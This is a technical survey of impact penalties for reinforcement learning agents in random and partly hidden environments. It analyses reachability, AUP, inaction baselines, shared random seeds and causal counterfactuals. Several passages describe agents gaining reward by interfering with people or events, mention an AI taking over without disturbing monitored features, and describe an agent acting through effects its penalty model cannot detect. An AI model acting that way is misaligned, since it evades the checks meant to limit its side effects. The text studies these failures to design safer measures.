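The entries are losses compared with doing nothing. A risk of one in a thousand barely changes the upper two rows, but it reduces the lower two from the maximum penalty to zero, even for deliberate smashing. The most cautious definitions therefore don't protect anything that could break by accident, which includes almost every physical object. The same problem arises in safe control. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that every policy in a stochastic environment has some likelihood of entering unsafe states, and it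 replaces a yes-or-no safety test with that likelihood.

The collapse happens because the formula takes the worst case separately for acting and for doing nothing, then subtracts. Using the same chance events on both sides would avoid it, but that is a decision about the baseline. Another repair is to exclude from the worst case any outcome with a probability below, say, 0.005, but the penalty then depends on how finely the designer models the world. If the designer merges ten steps into one, the chance that the vase breaks on its own in one step rises to about 0.01, and the worst case includes that break again. If the model distinguishes a hundred patterns of shards, each with probability 0.001, the worst case for the short route no longer includes a broken vase.

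The tail average can also fall to zero, but later, once the probability of losing the vase anyway exceeds $\alpha$. With a 0.001 chance of loss per step and $\alpha = 0.2$, this happens when the flower task takes 224 steps or more, so there is again no penalty for smashing the vase.

Applying the tail average at every step prevents this. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) studies agents that apply it to their remaining reward in this way. For the vase, the tail average raises the risk at each step from 0.001 to 0.005, so reachability after 224 steps is $0.995^{224} \approx 0.33$ instead of zero. The penalty is 0.33 for smashing the vase and about half that for taking the short route. The paper also covers the limiting case in which the agent maximizes the lowest possible total reward. A reachability measure built that way would have the worst-case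 problem again.

### The weakness of the expectation

Suppose ten vases stand on a shelf, and each is needed for a different flower task. One action is certain to break a single vase. Another has a 10% chance of bringing down the shelf and breaking all ten. Each action breaks one vase in expectation, so the expected loss, averaged over the ten tasks, is 0.1 for both. Most owners would consider the second action worse, particularly if they could replace one vase but not ten.

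Relative reachability over all states errs even further in the wrong direction, because each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. The penalty is 0.5 for the certain loss of one vase but just under 0.1, about a fifth as much, for a 10% chance of losing the whole shelf of ten.

The tail average reverses this ranking if the designer applies it to the total loss. In the worst fifth of runs, the shelf falls half the time, so the average loss is five vases, against one for the other action. Only a tail average of the total distinguishes vases that break together from vases that break independently. Applied to each vase separately, the tail average is 0.5 for each vase on the shelf, and it is also 0.5 for each of ten vases with an independent 10% risk, even though the worst fifth of runs with independent risks loses only about 2.4 vases on average.

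The choice among the four definitions affects the agent's behavior only if the agent computes the penalty before it knows the action's outcome. The usual formula computes the penalty from the state the agent ends up in, when the vase is already either whole or broken. If the vase can't break by itself, the penalty is then 0 or 1 under all four definitions, and an agent that maximizes its average reward expects to lose $0.1\lambda$ by taking the short route. To make that expected loss $0.5\lambda$ or $\lambda$, the designer has to compute reachability from the current state and the chosen action, as AUP does with its Q-values.

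Computing the loss before the outcome of an action is known also has a drawback, because a possible good outcome can offset a possible bad one. Suppose a wobbling vase will fall half the time if the robot leaves it alone, and grabbing it is equally likely to secure or break it. Before the outcome is known, the expected reachability of the flower task is 0.5 with or without the grab, so the loss is zero. If the loss is computed after the grab, with the still wobbling vase as the baseline, it is 0.5 whenever the grab fails, or 0.25 on average.

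### A threshold on the chance of return

Instead of charging for lost reachability, a designer can forbid the agent to let it fall too low. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, developed this idea for robots that explore places they don't know. They considered requiring a certain return and rejected it, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system. Their rule asks for a return probability of at least $\delta$, the safety level. If someone recalls the robot at a random time, a return policy $\pi_r$ must exist with

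$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr(\text{the robot gets back to } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big] \ \ge\ \delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the robot's probability distribution over possible dynamics $P$.

The order of the operations matters because the robot must use the same return policy in every candidate world. If the way back is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal, the robot knows that a way back exists but has only a 50% chance of taking it.

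The robot also can't replace its uncertainty with average dynamics, because averaging treats a fixed but unknown fact as a new random event at every step. Suppose a door is either always open or locked forever, with equal probability. The true chance of getting back through it is 0.5. In the averaged model, each push succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually.

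Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets the threshold is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for every case. Their algorithm still uses average dynamics, but it subtracts a correction for uncertainty at each step so that its estimate never exceeds the true return probability. For the door, the correction of 0.5 per push lowers the estimate from 1 to 0, while the true probability is 0.5. The estimated chance of failure is therefore twice the true one, and they report the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

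They also simulated a rover on a map of 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. It was scored on how much it reduced the entropy of its terrain model, which measures how much it learned.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so caution helped with the task itself. A rover that applied the 0.98 threshold to average dynamics did as badly as the unconstrained one. At a threshold of 1.0, safe exploration was no longer possible, a practical counterpart to the collapse in the flower example.

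This constraint has two gaps when applied to side effects in general. It protects only the ability to return to a starting state, so it has the interference problems of that baseline. It also treats all policies that satisfy it as equally acceptable, whether the return probability is 0.98 or 0.9999.

### Learning how reversible an action is

The threshold method needs a probability distribution over possible dynamics, whereas *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility from experience alone. The paper defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over policies, of returning to the state where the agent took it. This is undiscounted expected reachability with the previous state as its target. In a deterministic environment the degree is always 0 or 1, and randomness allows values in between.

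The method trains a neural network to tell which of two observations came first. If an agent moves freely between two situations, each order is about equally common. If one always precedes the other, an irreversible step probably lies between them. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the estimate $\bar\varphi$ is the probability that $s$ comes later than the state to which $a$ leads, among runs that contain both. They prove that

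$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\varphi_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\varphi_\pi$ is the probability that the agent's current policy $\pi$ returns to $s$. A very low estimate therefore identifies an action that this policy rarely undoes.

A better policy might undo the action easily. To cover that case, the paper assumes that the agent takes every action with at least probability $\rho$ in every state. An estimate below $\rho^K/2$ then proves that the agent cannot reliably undo the action within $K$ steps. This guarantee is weak when undoing an action takes many steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the paper shows a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the agent has four possible moves and picks one at random a tenth of the time, $\rho$ is 0.025, and a proof would need an estimate below about $3\times10^{-28}$. In practice the estimates matched the truth well in Sokoban,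 which the theory does not explain.

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. One agent pays a penalty for transitions that look hard to reverse, but can still make them if the reward is high enough. The other rejects any action whose estimate is below a threshold and picks again. In a small world where walking on grass ruins it, a standard agent ignored the difference between the grass and a stone path, while the agent with the penalty learned to keep to the path. The agent that rejects actions, with a threshold of 0.2, spoiled no grass throughout training but learned more slowly. A threshold set too low lets irreversible actions through, and one set too high can stop the agent from learning its task.

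Moves in the grass world and Sokoban are deterministic, so these tests provide little evidence about graded risk. By the paper's bound, an accurate estimator with a threshold of 0.2 never rejects an action that the agent's policy undoes with probability above 0.4. It therefore accepts a short route with a 90% chance of leaving the vase whole on every trip, although after ten trips the vase has only a 35% chance of being whole. Moldovan and Abbeel's threshold applies to a whole policy, so repeated small risks count against the policy.

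Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replace the neural network with a simple count. After each action, their agent checks whether it returns to the same state within $K$ steps, keeps a running average $\Phi$ of the results, and receives a penalty of $\lambda(1-\Phi)$. They object that the earlier method's estimates can reflect an agent's habits rather than facts about the world. Their count has the same fault, since it measures how often the agent returns, not how often it could. A robot that walks to the door and stays there would be penalized for every step, even though it could walk back.

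Their agent also has a rollback, which returns it to the previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a gridworld with a cliff, the full method cut falls by more than 99.8%, but removing the components one at a time showed that the rollback was responsible for most of the improvement. A robot that breaks a vase can't return to the previous state, as an agent in a simulator can.

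### Risk-averse penalties for side effects

Few researchers have put risk aversion directly into a side-effect penalty. *Be Considerate* (2021) comes closest. Its agent earns extra reward according to how well others could do in the state it leaves behind. The agent holds a probability distribution over the others' possible value functions, and the designer can use either the average or the lowest value. The paper suggests that using the lowest may help to avoid rare disasters. However, this minimum covers only uncertainty about what people want, and the agent still averages over the chance results of its actions. The minimum can also stop distinguishing between states, because a single far-fetched value function that rates every state at zero makes it zero everywhere.

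Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, compare the trade-off between value and impact to the one between return and risk in finance, and suggest borrowing objectives from economics in future work. Overman and Bayati adjust the penalty weight so that the long-run average of a loss stays at or below a target. This limits how often damage happens, but even the worst disaster counts as at most one full loss.

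Research on safe reinforcement learning has developed tail averages much further. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which an agent maximizes its reward subject to a limit on the tail average of a cost. The designer has to supply the cost. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the paper on future tasks that penalizing risk keeps an agent from getting trapped or damaged, but doesn't protect a vase that the reward function leaves out. An impact measure could serve as the cost, though nobody seems to have published a test of that combination.

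The nearest evidence comes from *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compared several methods on simulated running robots with noisy actions. When costs arose state by state, methods that constrained an expectation did much better than those that constrained a tail average, which were too conservative and performed poorly. Those costs were not impact penalties, but an impact penalty applied at every step has the same form.

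### Which definition to use

Expected reachability is the best default for losses that are common and replaceable. A robot that chips a cup on one trip in ten will chip about a hundred cups in a thousand trips, so its owner's replacement bill depends on the average. Expected reachability is also the only one of the four definitions that gives the short route a lower penalty than smashing at every level of background risk, unless the loss is certain anyway.

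A tail average of the total loss is better when one event, such as a fire or a wrong command on a shared server, can destroy many things at once. The share $\alpha$ must be larger than the probability that the target is lost anyway, or the penalty disappears. It must also be larger than the risks that the designer wants to tell apart, because with a share of one tenth the short route already gets the same penalty as smashing the vase. For long tasks, the designer should apply the average at each step.

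Probability-one reachability suits systems in which the agent can retry and nothing else can destroy the target. A software agent that edits a record over an unreliable connection can keep trying until it restores the old version, as long as the backup is safe. Worst-case reachability would count that edit as irreversible, since the connection might fail every time. The worst-case measure makes sense only where disturbances have known limits, as with a valve that may open at most 2% too far, and where the target survives all of them while the agent is idle.

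A minimum probability of return suits losses that would end the mission, such as a rover getting stuck in a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework accepts several constraints, each with its own safety level, so a designer can cap the probability of a few named disasters and handle ordinary damage with an expected penalty.

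## Comparing with doing nothing when chance also acts

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the inaction baseline prevents interference because any event the agent did not cause would also have happened if the agent had done nothing. This argument can fail when events depend on chance. A clumsy visitor may knock over a vase in reality but not in the imagined baseline, even though the robot does nothing in both.

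### The future-task method

The paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues contains a proof that makes it easy to see where chance causes trouble. The proof concerns their bonus for remaining able to reach possible future goals. At each step, the current task ends with probability $1-\gamma$, and the algorithm simulates a new task that starts from the state the agent has reached. Each new task consists of reaching one goal state. Let $F(i)$ be the probability of drawing task $i$, and let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that the best policy for it takes from state $s$. The bonus in a non-final state $s_T$ is

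$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)=\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one.

With the task reward set to zero, a policy $\pi$ still earns a total of

$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}\gamma^T r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\Big].$$

An interference incentive therefore exists if $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for some policy $\pi$, where $\pi'$ is the baseline policy.

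This plain bonus creates such an incentive even without chance. In the paper's smallest example, the world moves permanently from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ unless the agent prevents it, much as a dish disappears once someone eats it. Idling earns $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)+\gamma\beta F(1)$. Preventing the change forever earns $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)+\gamma\beta\,(F(0)+\gamma F(1))$, because the agent can still do a task that needs the dish and could still reach $x_1$ one step later. Prevention earns more whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent takes the dish away unless the task that needs $x_1$ is at least a hundred times as likely as the one that needs $x_0$.

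The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed $\pi'$ since the start and is now in state $s'_T$. Both agents set off for the goal, the first to arrive waits, and the reward comes only when both are there:

$$V_i(s_T,s'_T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\big].$$

If someone has eaten the dish in the reference agent's world, the real agent gains nothing by having saved it.

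In a deterministic environment, the proof comes down to one line for each goal and time step:

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\ \le\ \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}\ =\ \gamma^{\max(N_i(s'_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}.$$

The left side is what an agent earns under any policy, and the right side is what an idle agent earns, because an idle agent is in the same state as the reference agent. No policy therefore earns more than idling.

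### The step that fails

When results are random, the inequality still holds for every possible pair of arrival times, but the equality does not. It assumes that an idle agent and its reference agent arrive together. The paper's value function draws the two agents' next states separately and multiplies the probabilities:

$$V_i(s,s')=\sum_{n}P(N_i(s)=n)\sum_{n'}P(N_i(s')=n')\,\gamma^{\max(n,n')}.$$

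When chance also acts, two agents that start in the same state can arrive at different times, so an idle agent loses part of its bonus while it waits for a copy of itself to arrive.

Krakovna and colleagues describe such a case in an appendix. A person walks into the room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Ignore discounting and consider only the future task that needs an intact vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in the actual course of events and, independently, in the reference course. The probability that both the actual and reference agents can do the task is therefore $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. If the agent stops the person, the actual vase always survives and this probability rises to 0.90, so the agent gets more reward by interfering.

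Relative reachability with an inaction baseline has the same fault. An idle robot's expected penalty for this target is 0.09, because in 9% of cases the vase is whole in the baseline but broken in reality. Stopping the visitor reduces that penalty to zero.

In general, if an accident happens with probability $p$, preventing it gains $(1-p)-(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$. The gain is largest, at 0.25, when $p=0.5$. It is zero for an event that is certain to happen, such as the belt delivering its dish in the sushi world, so that test could not have revealed the problem. The agents in the paper's experiments estimated the baseline by sampling from their past experience of staying put. This did no harm in those deterministic gridworlds, but in a random environment each sample would be a separate draw.

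The fault can appear even when nothing in the room is at risk. Suppose a sticky door makes a future task take one step or three, with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.9$. An idle agent and the reference agent both arrive after one step only a quarter of the time, so the bonus is $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.729\approx0.772$. If the agent wedges the door open, it always arrives after one step, so only the reference agent can cause a delay, and the bonus rises to about 0.815. The agent therefore gains by removing randomness from its surroundings, although no one asked it to.

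### Sharing chance events or averaging over them

Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's course with one specific alternative, in which it is already fixed whether the visitor will knock over the vase. In a simulator, the random seed determines this, because the program generates all its chance events from that number. Their refined definition requires the baseline policy to be optimal for each seed.

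With a shared seed, the vase survives in both courses with probability 0.90 whether the robot does nothing or stops the visitor, so the robot no longer gains by interfering. The earlier proof also works again. Fixing the seed makes every run deterministic, so an idle agent and its reference follow the same path and arrive at the same time, provided they use the same policy for the future task. No policy beats idling for any seed, so none beats it on average.

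The paper leaves the stochastic case to future work because it is unclear how to apply the refinement outside a simulator. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna called the seed proposal "not very satisfying" for that reason and described the question as open. No later paper seems to have proved the result for random environments without assuming a shared seed. *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022) proves instead that its total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel present that penalty, each step adds $\gamma$ times the new distance from the baseline and subtracts the old distance, so everything but the last term cancels. Randomness does not affect this cancellation because it happens within each run. However, the designer still has to choose a baseline run for the final comparison, and an idle agent is penalized if the accidents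 in that run differ from those in its own.

AUP avoids the problem differently. Naiff and Goel point out that its baseline consists of Q-values, which already average over chance, so the baseline is not random. AUP's no-interference proof therefore needs no shared seed.

The designer has to average both sides of the comparison. If the penalty compares the average idle outcome with the state that actually results, the vase is broken in 10% of idle runs and the robot gets no credit for that future task. In the other 90%, it gets credit of 0.9, the most the baseline allows. The mean is again 0.81, and stopping the visitor still raises it to 0.90. AUP avoids this problem because it computes both sides before chance acts.

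Averaging can hide the robot's effects, though. Suppose the robot stops the visitor but then handles the vase itself, with its own independent 10% risk of breaking it. The vase's chance of survival is 0.9 either way, so AUP gives no penalty if its only auxiliary goal is to have an intact vase at the end. Yet the robot changes what happens to the vase in 18% of cases. In 9% it saves a vase that the visitor would have broken, and in another 9% it breaks one that would have survived.

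The table gives the probability that the future task earns its reward under each comparison. When the comparison uses averages, this probability is the smaller of the two chances of survival.

| Comparison | Do nothing | Stop the visitor | Stop the visitor and add an independent 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Shared chance events | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Averages | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

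In the last entry, the averaged penalty lets accidents the robot prevents cancel out vases it breaks, as with the wobbling vase that a grab may either secure or break. Someone who cares only about the odds would not object to this. The shared seed prevents such cancellation between one chance history and another, and it is the better comparison wherever a designer can obtain it.

AUP averages only over what the agent cannot yet foresee. If the robot sees the visitor stumble towards the shelf before it acts, the value of the intact-vase goal under inaction drops to nearly zero, so saving the vase becomes a large change. More information therefore moves AUP closer to the shared-seed comparison, though the average is harder to define when a curtain hides the vase.

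### Using the same seed is not enough

Even in a simulator, two runs with the same seed may not have the same chance events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using epidemic simulations. An ordinary random number generator produces one long list, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Suppose a researcher adds a placebo vaccine, and the program draws one number per recipient to check whether it worked. Every later event then gets a different number, including infections unrelated to the vaccine. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that the outcomes of paired runs quickly lose their correlation after the first difference.

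With an impact penalty, this again gives a robot with a task a reason to interfere as soon as it moves. Suppose the robot has an errand across the room, and its first step uses one extra random number, perhaps to check whether it slips. The visitor now gets a new number, so the actual and baseline vases survive independently and the bonus falls to 0.81. If the robot also stops the visitor, the bonus is 0.90. The formal definition misses this incentive because it considers a robot with no task, which would sit still as required.

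Buffalo and colleagues fix the software fault by giving every chance event its own number, computed from the seed and a name for the event:

$$U_e = g(\text{seed},\ \text{name of event } e).$$

If the visitor's random number is tied to a name such as "the visitor passes the shelf at step 12", an extra draw by the robot leaves that number unchanged. An older remedy uses a separate list of random numbers for each class of event, but events within a class can still disturb one another. One way to test the program is to add draws that should change nothing and see whether any outcome changes. A change reveals a fault, but the program may still have faults if the outcomes stay the same.

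The seed must also control the agents' random choices. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports running a robot controller three times from each seed in a deterministic simulator. The three runs gave inconsistent results on 39% to 60% of seeds because the controller sampled its actions without using the seed. When the experimenters seeded the sampling too, all three runs agreed on each of 100 seeds. In the future-task method, the real and reference agents both act during the imagined task, so they need to share their random choices as well.

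The experimenters used repeated runs without any change as a placebo and subtracted the differences those runs produced. This is a sensible way to measure an intervention, but subtracting the same amount from every impact penalty would not remove the incentive to interfere. With separate draws, it would lower the idle robot's penalty from 0.09 to zero and the interfering robot's from zero to $-0.09$, so the gap between them would stay the same.

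### Transition probabilities do not settle the alternative

Outside a simulator, nobody can look up what the visitor would have done, and even perfect knowledge of the MDP may not be enough to work it out. The usual tool for such questions is a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function $s'=f(s,a,u)$ of the state, the action and a chance variable $u$. To find what would have happened under another action, one holds $u$ fixed and changes $a$.

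Consider again the robot that replaces the visitor's 10% risk with its own. At least three causal models fit these two probabilities:

- A tremor in the building decides the vase's fate whatever the robot does, so the two courses never differ.
- Two unrelated accidents decide it, so the courses differ in 18% of cases.
- The vase breaks under one action only on occasions when it would survive the other, so they differ in 20% of cases.

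Outcome data cannot distinguish these models, because the robot can take only one of the two actions on each occasion. The shared-seed penalty for this behaviour depends on which model is right, so knowing all the transition probabilities is not enough to determine it. The designer also has to specify how the chance events work.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the choice of model can also change the answer. In their example, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The model lays each action's probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and uses the same random point to pick the outcome of either action. The order of the outcomes along the line doesn't affect the transition probabilities, but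 it does affect what the second action would have produced when the first produced outcome 2. This would have been outcome 3 if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

They rule out odd answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Changing the action may change the outcome only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the outcome that occurred. In the example, outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 has not, so stability excludes a switch from 2 to 3. One model that meets the condition is the Gumbel-max model,

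$$s'=\arg\max_j\ \big\{\log P(j\mid s,a)+g_j\big\},$$

where each $g_j$ is a random number from a standard Gumbel distribution. A designer can use it with any table of transition probabilities by keeping the same $g_j$ for both actions.

For an impact penalty, this convenience has a drawback, because whether the penalty detects the damage depends on how finely the designer models chance. If the designer treats the vase's fate as one event with two outcomes, both actions give the same odds, so the Gumbel-max model produces the same outcome for both. The robot that replaces the visitor's risk with its own then receives no penalty, just as it does with averages. It is penalized only if the designer models the visitor's stumble and the robot's fumble as separate events with separate random numbers.

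*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) avoids choosing one model by computing the lowest and highest probability over all models that fit. In a three-state example, the range for some transitions runs from 0 to 1, which gives a designer no information. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of one of these transitions from its ordinary 0.60 to 0.65, even though its outcome was possible in the observed step and did not occur. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable and add an assumption that excludes it. With that assumption and stability, the range shrinks to exactly 0.60. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives such bounds when the transition probabilities are known only within intervals.

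A cautious designer might penalize the robot for the largest difference that any fitting model allows. Doing nothing would still carry no penalty, because every model gives the same result for the same state and action. But suppose the robot takes one harmless step and the visitor's risk stays at 10%. In some fitting model, the vase's fate differs in 20% of cases, so the robot would receive the full penalty for that step. Assuming stability removes this penalty, but also removes it for a robot that replaces the visitor's risk with its own. To separate the two cases, the designer needs to know what causes the accidents.

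### Small movements with large effects

Giving each event its own random number fixes a fault in the program, but a chaotic environment has a similar fault because every movement eventually affects everything else. Suppose small air currents determine whether the visitor stumbles, and any step by the robot alters those currents. Any step therefore effectively gives the visitor a new random draw. The bonus drops to 0.81, and stopping the visitor restores it to 0.90, even though the designer has shared every random number correctly.

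In chaotic systems, estimates of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing also become unreliable after a while. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, simulated two standard chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler. They inferred the random disturbances from noisy observations of one run, then replayed them from a starting point shifted by one ten-thousandth. In the Lorenz system, the replayed run diverged from the reference course at about step 500, even with the true parameters. It diverged at about step 300 with estimated parameters, and at about step 10 with parameters sampled from their estimated distribution. In a non-chaotic model of population growth, the replay stayed close to the reference course even though they moved the starting value from 10 to 20.

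Their estimates of what had actually happened remained accurate throughout, so a good fit to past data does not show that a model will give reliable baselines. The experimental conditions were also favorable, since the experimenters knew the form of the equations and the type of noise.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, doubt that an agent should be penalized for such effects at all. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. A shared-seed comparison would penalize the AI for the full effect of the changed result. Armstrong and Levinstein count the AI's choice of breakfast as low impact, because countless minor events could have changed the result and nobody could have predicted the direction. For effects of this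 kind, comparing probabilities is the better method because it ignores individual histories.

### Comparing the odds of coarse features

Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline a world in which nobody successfully switches the AI on. The signal that starts it passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that both possibilities have a definite probability. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives. They describe the world by a list $V$ of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measure impact as

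$$\max_{v}\ \big|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid \neg X)\big|.$$

They want millions or billions of features, so that a powerful AI cannot take over without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the features, because the AI only has to estimate their probabilities. Some features are unsuitable because they follow directly from switching the AI on, such as its own electricity consumption. The features must also be coarse, because in full detail every possible world either contains a running AI or does not, and so has probability zero on one side of the comparison. At that level of detail, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is infinite.

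When the features are random, the maximum over complete lists detects an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but it can miss one that makes everything less safe. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 vases, each with an independent 10% risk of breaking, and the AI raises every risk to 50%. Without the AI, the most likely outcome is that all the vases survive, which has a probability of only $0.9^{100}\approx0.00003$. No combination is more likely than that with or without the AI, so the measured impact cannot exceed 0.00003, although the expected number of broken vases has risen from 10 to 50. Comparing each vase's risk separately gives a difference of 0.4 per vase, and the sum of these differences grows with the damage. The sum does not show whether the vases tend to break together, but a tail average of the total loss would.

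The paper offers other measures that also compare probabilities. One measures how much the expected value of any utility function in a large set depends on whether the AI is on, given various other facts. AUP is similar but measures what the agent could achieve rather than what is likely to happen. Another measure treats an AI as low-impact if it is hard to detect. An observer receives a random share of all the data about the world at some later time, such as fifty years on. The measure is the smallest share at which the evidence for or against the AI's presence is expected to exceed ten to one. A smaller share means a larger impact, so a designer has to reverse the sign of this quantity before subtracting it as a penalty.

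Naiff and Goel carry the coarse features over to an MDP. They allow various ways of comparing the actual features with the random baseline features, such as the expected size of the largest difference. If the only feature is 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, and the actual and baseline outcomes are drawn separately, an idle robot has an impact of 0.18 and a robot that stops the visitor has an impact of only 0.10. Coarse features alone therefore do not prevent interference. The designer has to average each feature in both the actual and baseline cases before taking the difference, which gives 0 for doing nothing and 0.10 for stopping the visitor.

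They also argue that the features must reflect what people care about. Otherwise, slightly unbalancing the Earth, and so shifting the planets' orbits over a billion years, would count as a far larger change than killing everyone. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they want the measure to cover only predictable effects. If the AI cannot predict a feature, the feature's two probabilities tend to be close anyway. A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that if an agent is not penalized for effects that are hard to model, it has an incentive to act through them. An agent cannot deliberately use an effect that it cannot predict, so the danger arises when the model that computes the penalty is weaker than the one the agent uses for planning. Using the same model for both would prevent this.

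Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) implement a comparison of distributions in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and some levels contain "spawners" that create new cells at random. Because a single baseline state is not usable in chaotic environments, they record 1,000 successive states after the agent's run ends and 1,000 from a run in which it did nothing. For each set, they average how often each type of cell occupies each square, then compute how far the cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. In levels with random events, two runs in which the agent does nothing still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ recorded states.

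Averaging over time works for patterns that die and regrow, but not for a vase, which stays broken once it breaks. A single run shows only whether the vase broke, so the designer cannot estimate a 10% risk of breakage from one run, even with a million successive states. Estimating that risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 runs.

Shared chance events are useful here too. If a designer estimates the two averages from 1,000 separate runs each, an idle robot will typically appear to change the vase's chance of survival by about one percentage point, and it will receive a penalty if changes in either direction are penalized. If the two sets of runs share their chance events, the estimates for an idle robot are identical and the penalty is exactly zero. For other actions, sharing reduces the error as long as the paired runs stay similar. In a chaotic environment they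 diverge, so the designer will need more runs to measure effects far in the future.

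## Penalties computed from beliefs when the state is partly hidden

Relative reachability and AUP both compute the penalty from the current state. If a curtain hides part of the room, the robot doesn't know the current state, so its designer has to compute the penalty from a belief about the state instead. There are several ways to do this, and only some of them penalize the robot for looking behind the curtain.

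### How a belief changes

Suppose an agent with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and then receives observation $o$. Bayes' rule gives its new probability for each state $s'$:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum is the probability that the action leads to $s'$, and $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of the observation if it does. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

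For example, a robot knows that the vase behind the curtain is whole. It then walks past on a wet floor and has a 0.1 probability of breaking the vase. Its microphone registers a crash 80% of the time if the vase is broken and 5% of the time if it is whole. The probability of a break and a crash signal is $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, and the probability of a false signal is $0.9\times0.05=0.045$. The robot's belief that the vase is broken is therefore $0.08/0.125=0.64$ after a signal and $0.02/0.875\approx0.023$ if there is none.

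The robot never sees the vase but can still learn about it from related evidence. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if a person gives the agent feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger a side effect, such as the wet floor.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has it, its past actions and observations give it no more information about the current state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, mentions exceptions, such as models in which observations or actions arrive with a delay. The full history of actions and observations is always sufficient, but it grows with every step.

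### A decision process over beliefs

Because the belief is sufficient, a designer can rewrite the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. An action leads from one belief to several possible next beliefs, depending on the observation. In the example, the step past the curtain leads to the belief 0.64 with probability 0.125 and to the belief 0.023 with probability 0.875. The reward for an action is the average over the states the agent might be in:

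$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that things are good. They answer that if the agent's model of the world is correct, its beliefs match the true frequencies, so its average reward is the true expected reward. The same holds for a penalty of 1 for a broken vase. The robot's penalty is 0.64 after a crash signal and 0.023 after silence, which averages to 0.1, the true risk. Switching off its microphone wouldn't lower this average, because the robot would then believe there was a 0.1 chance of breakage every time. None of this is guaranteed if the robot's model is wrong.

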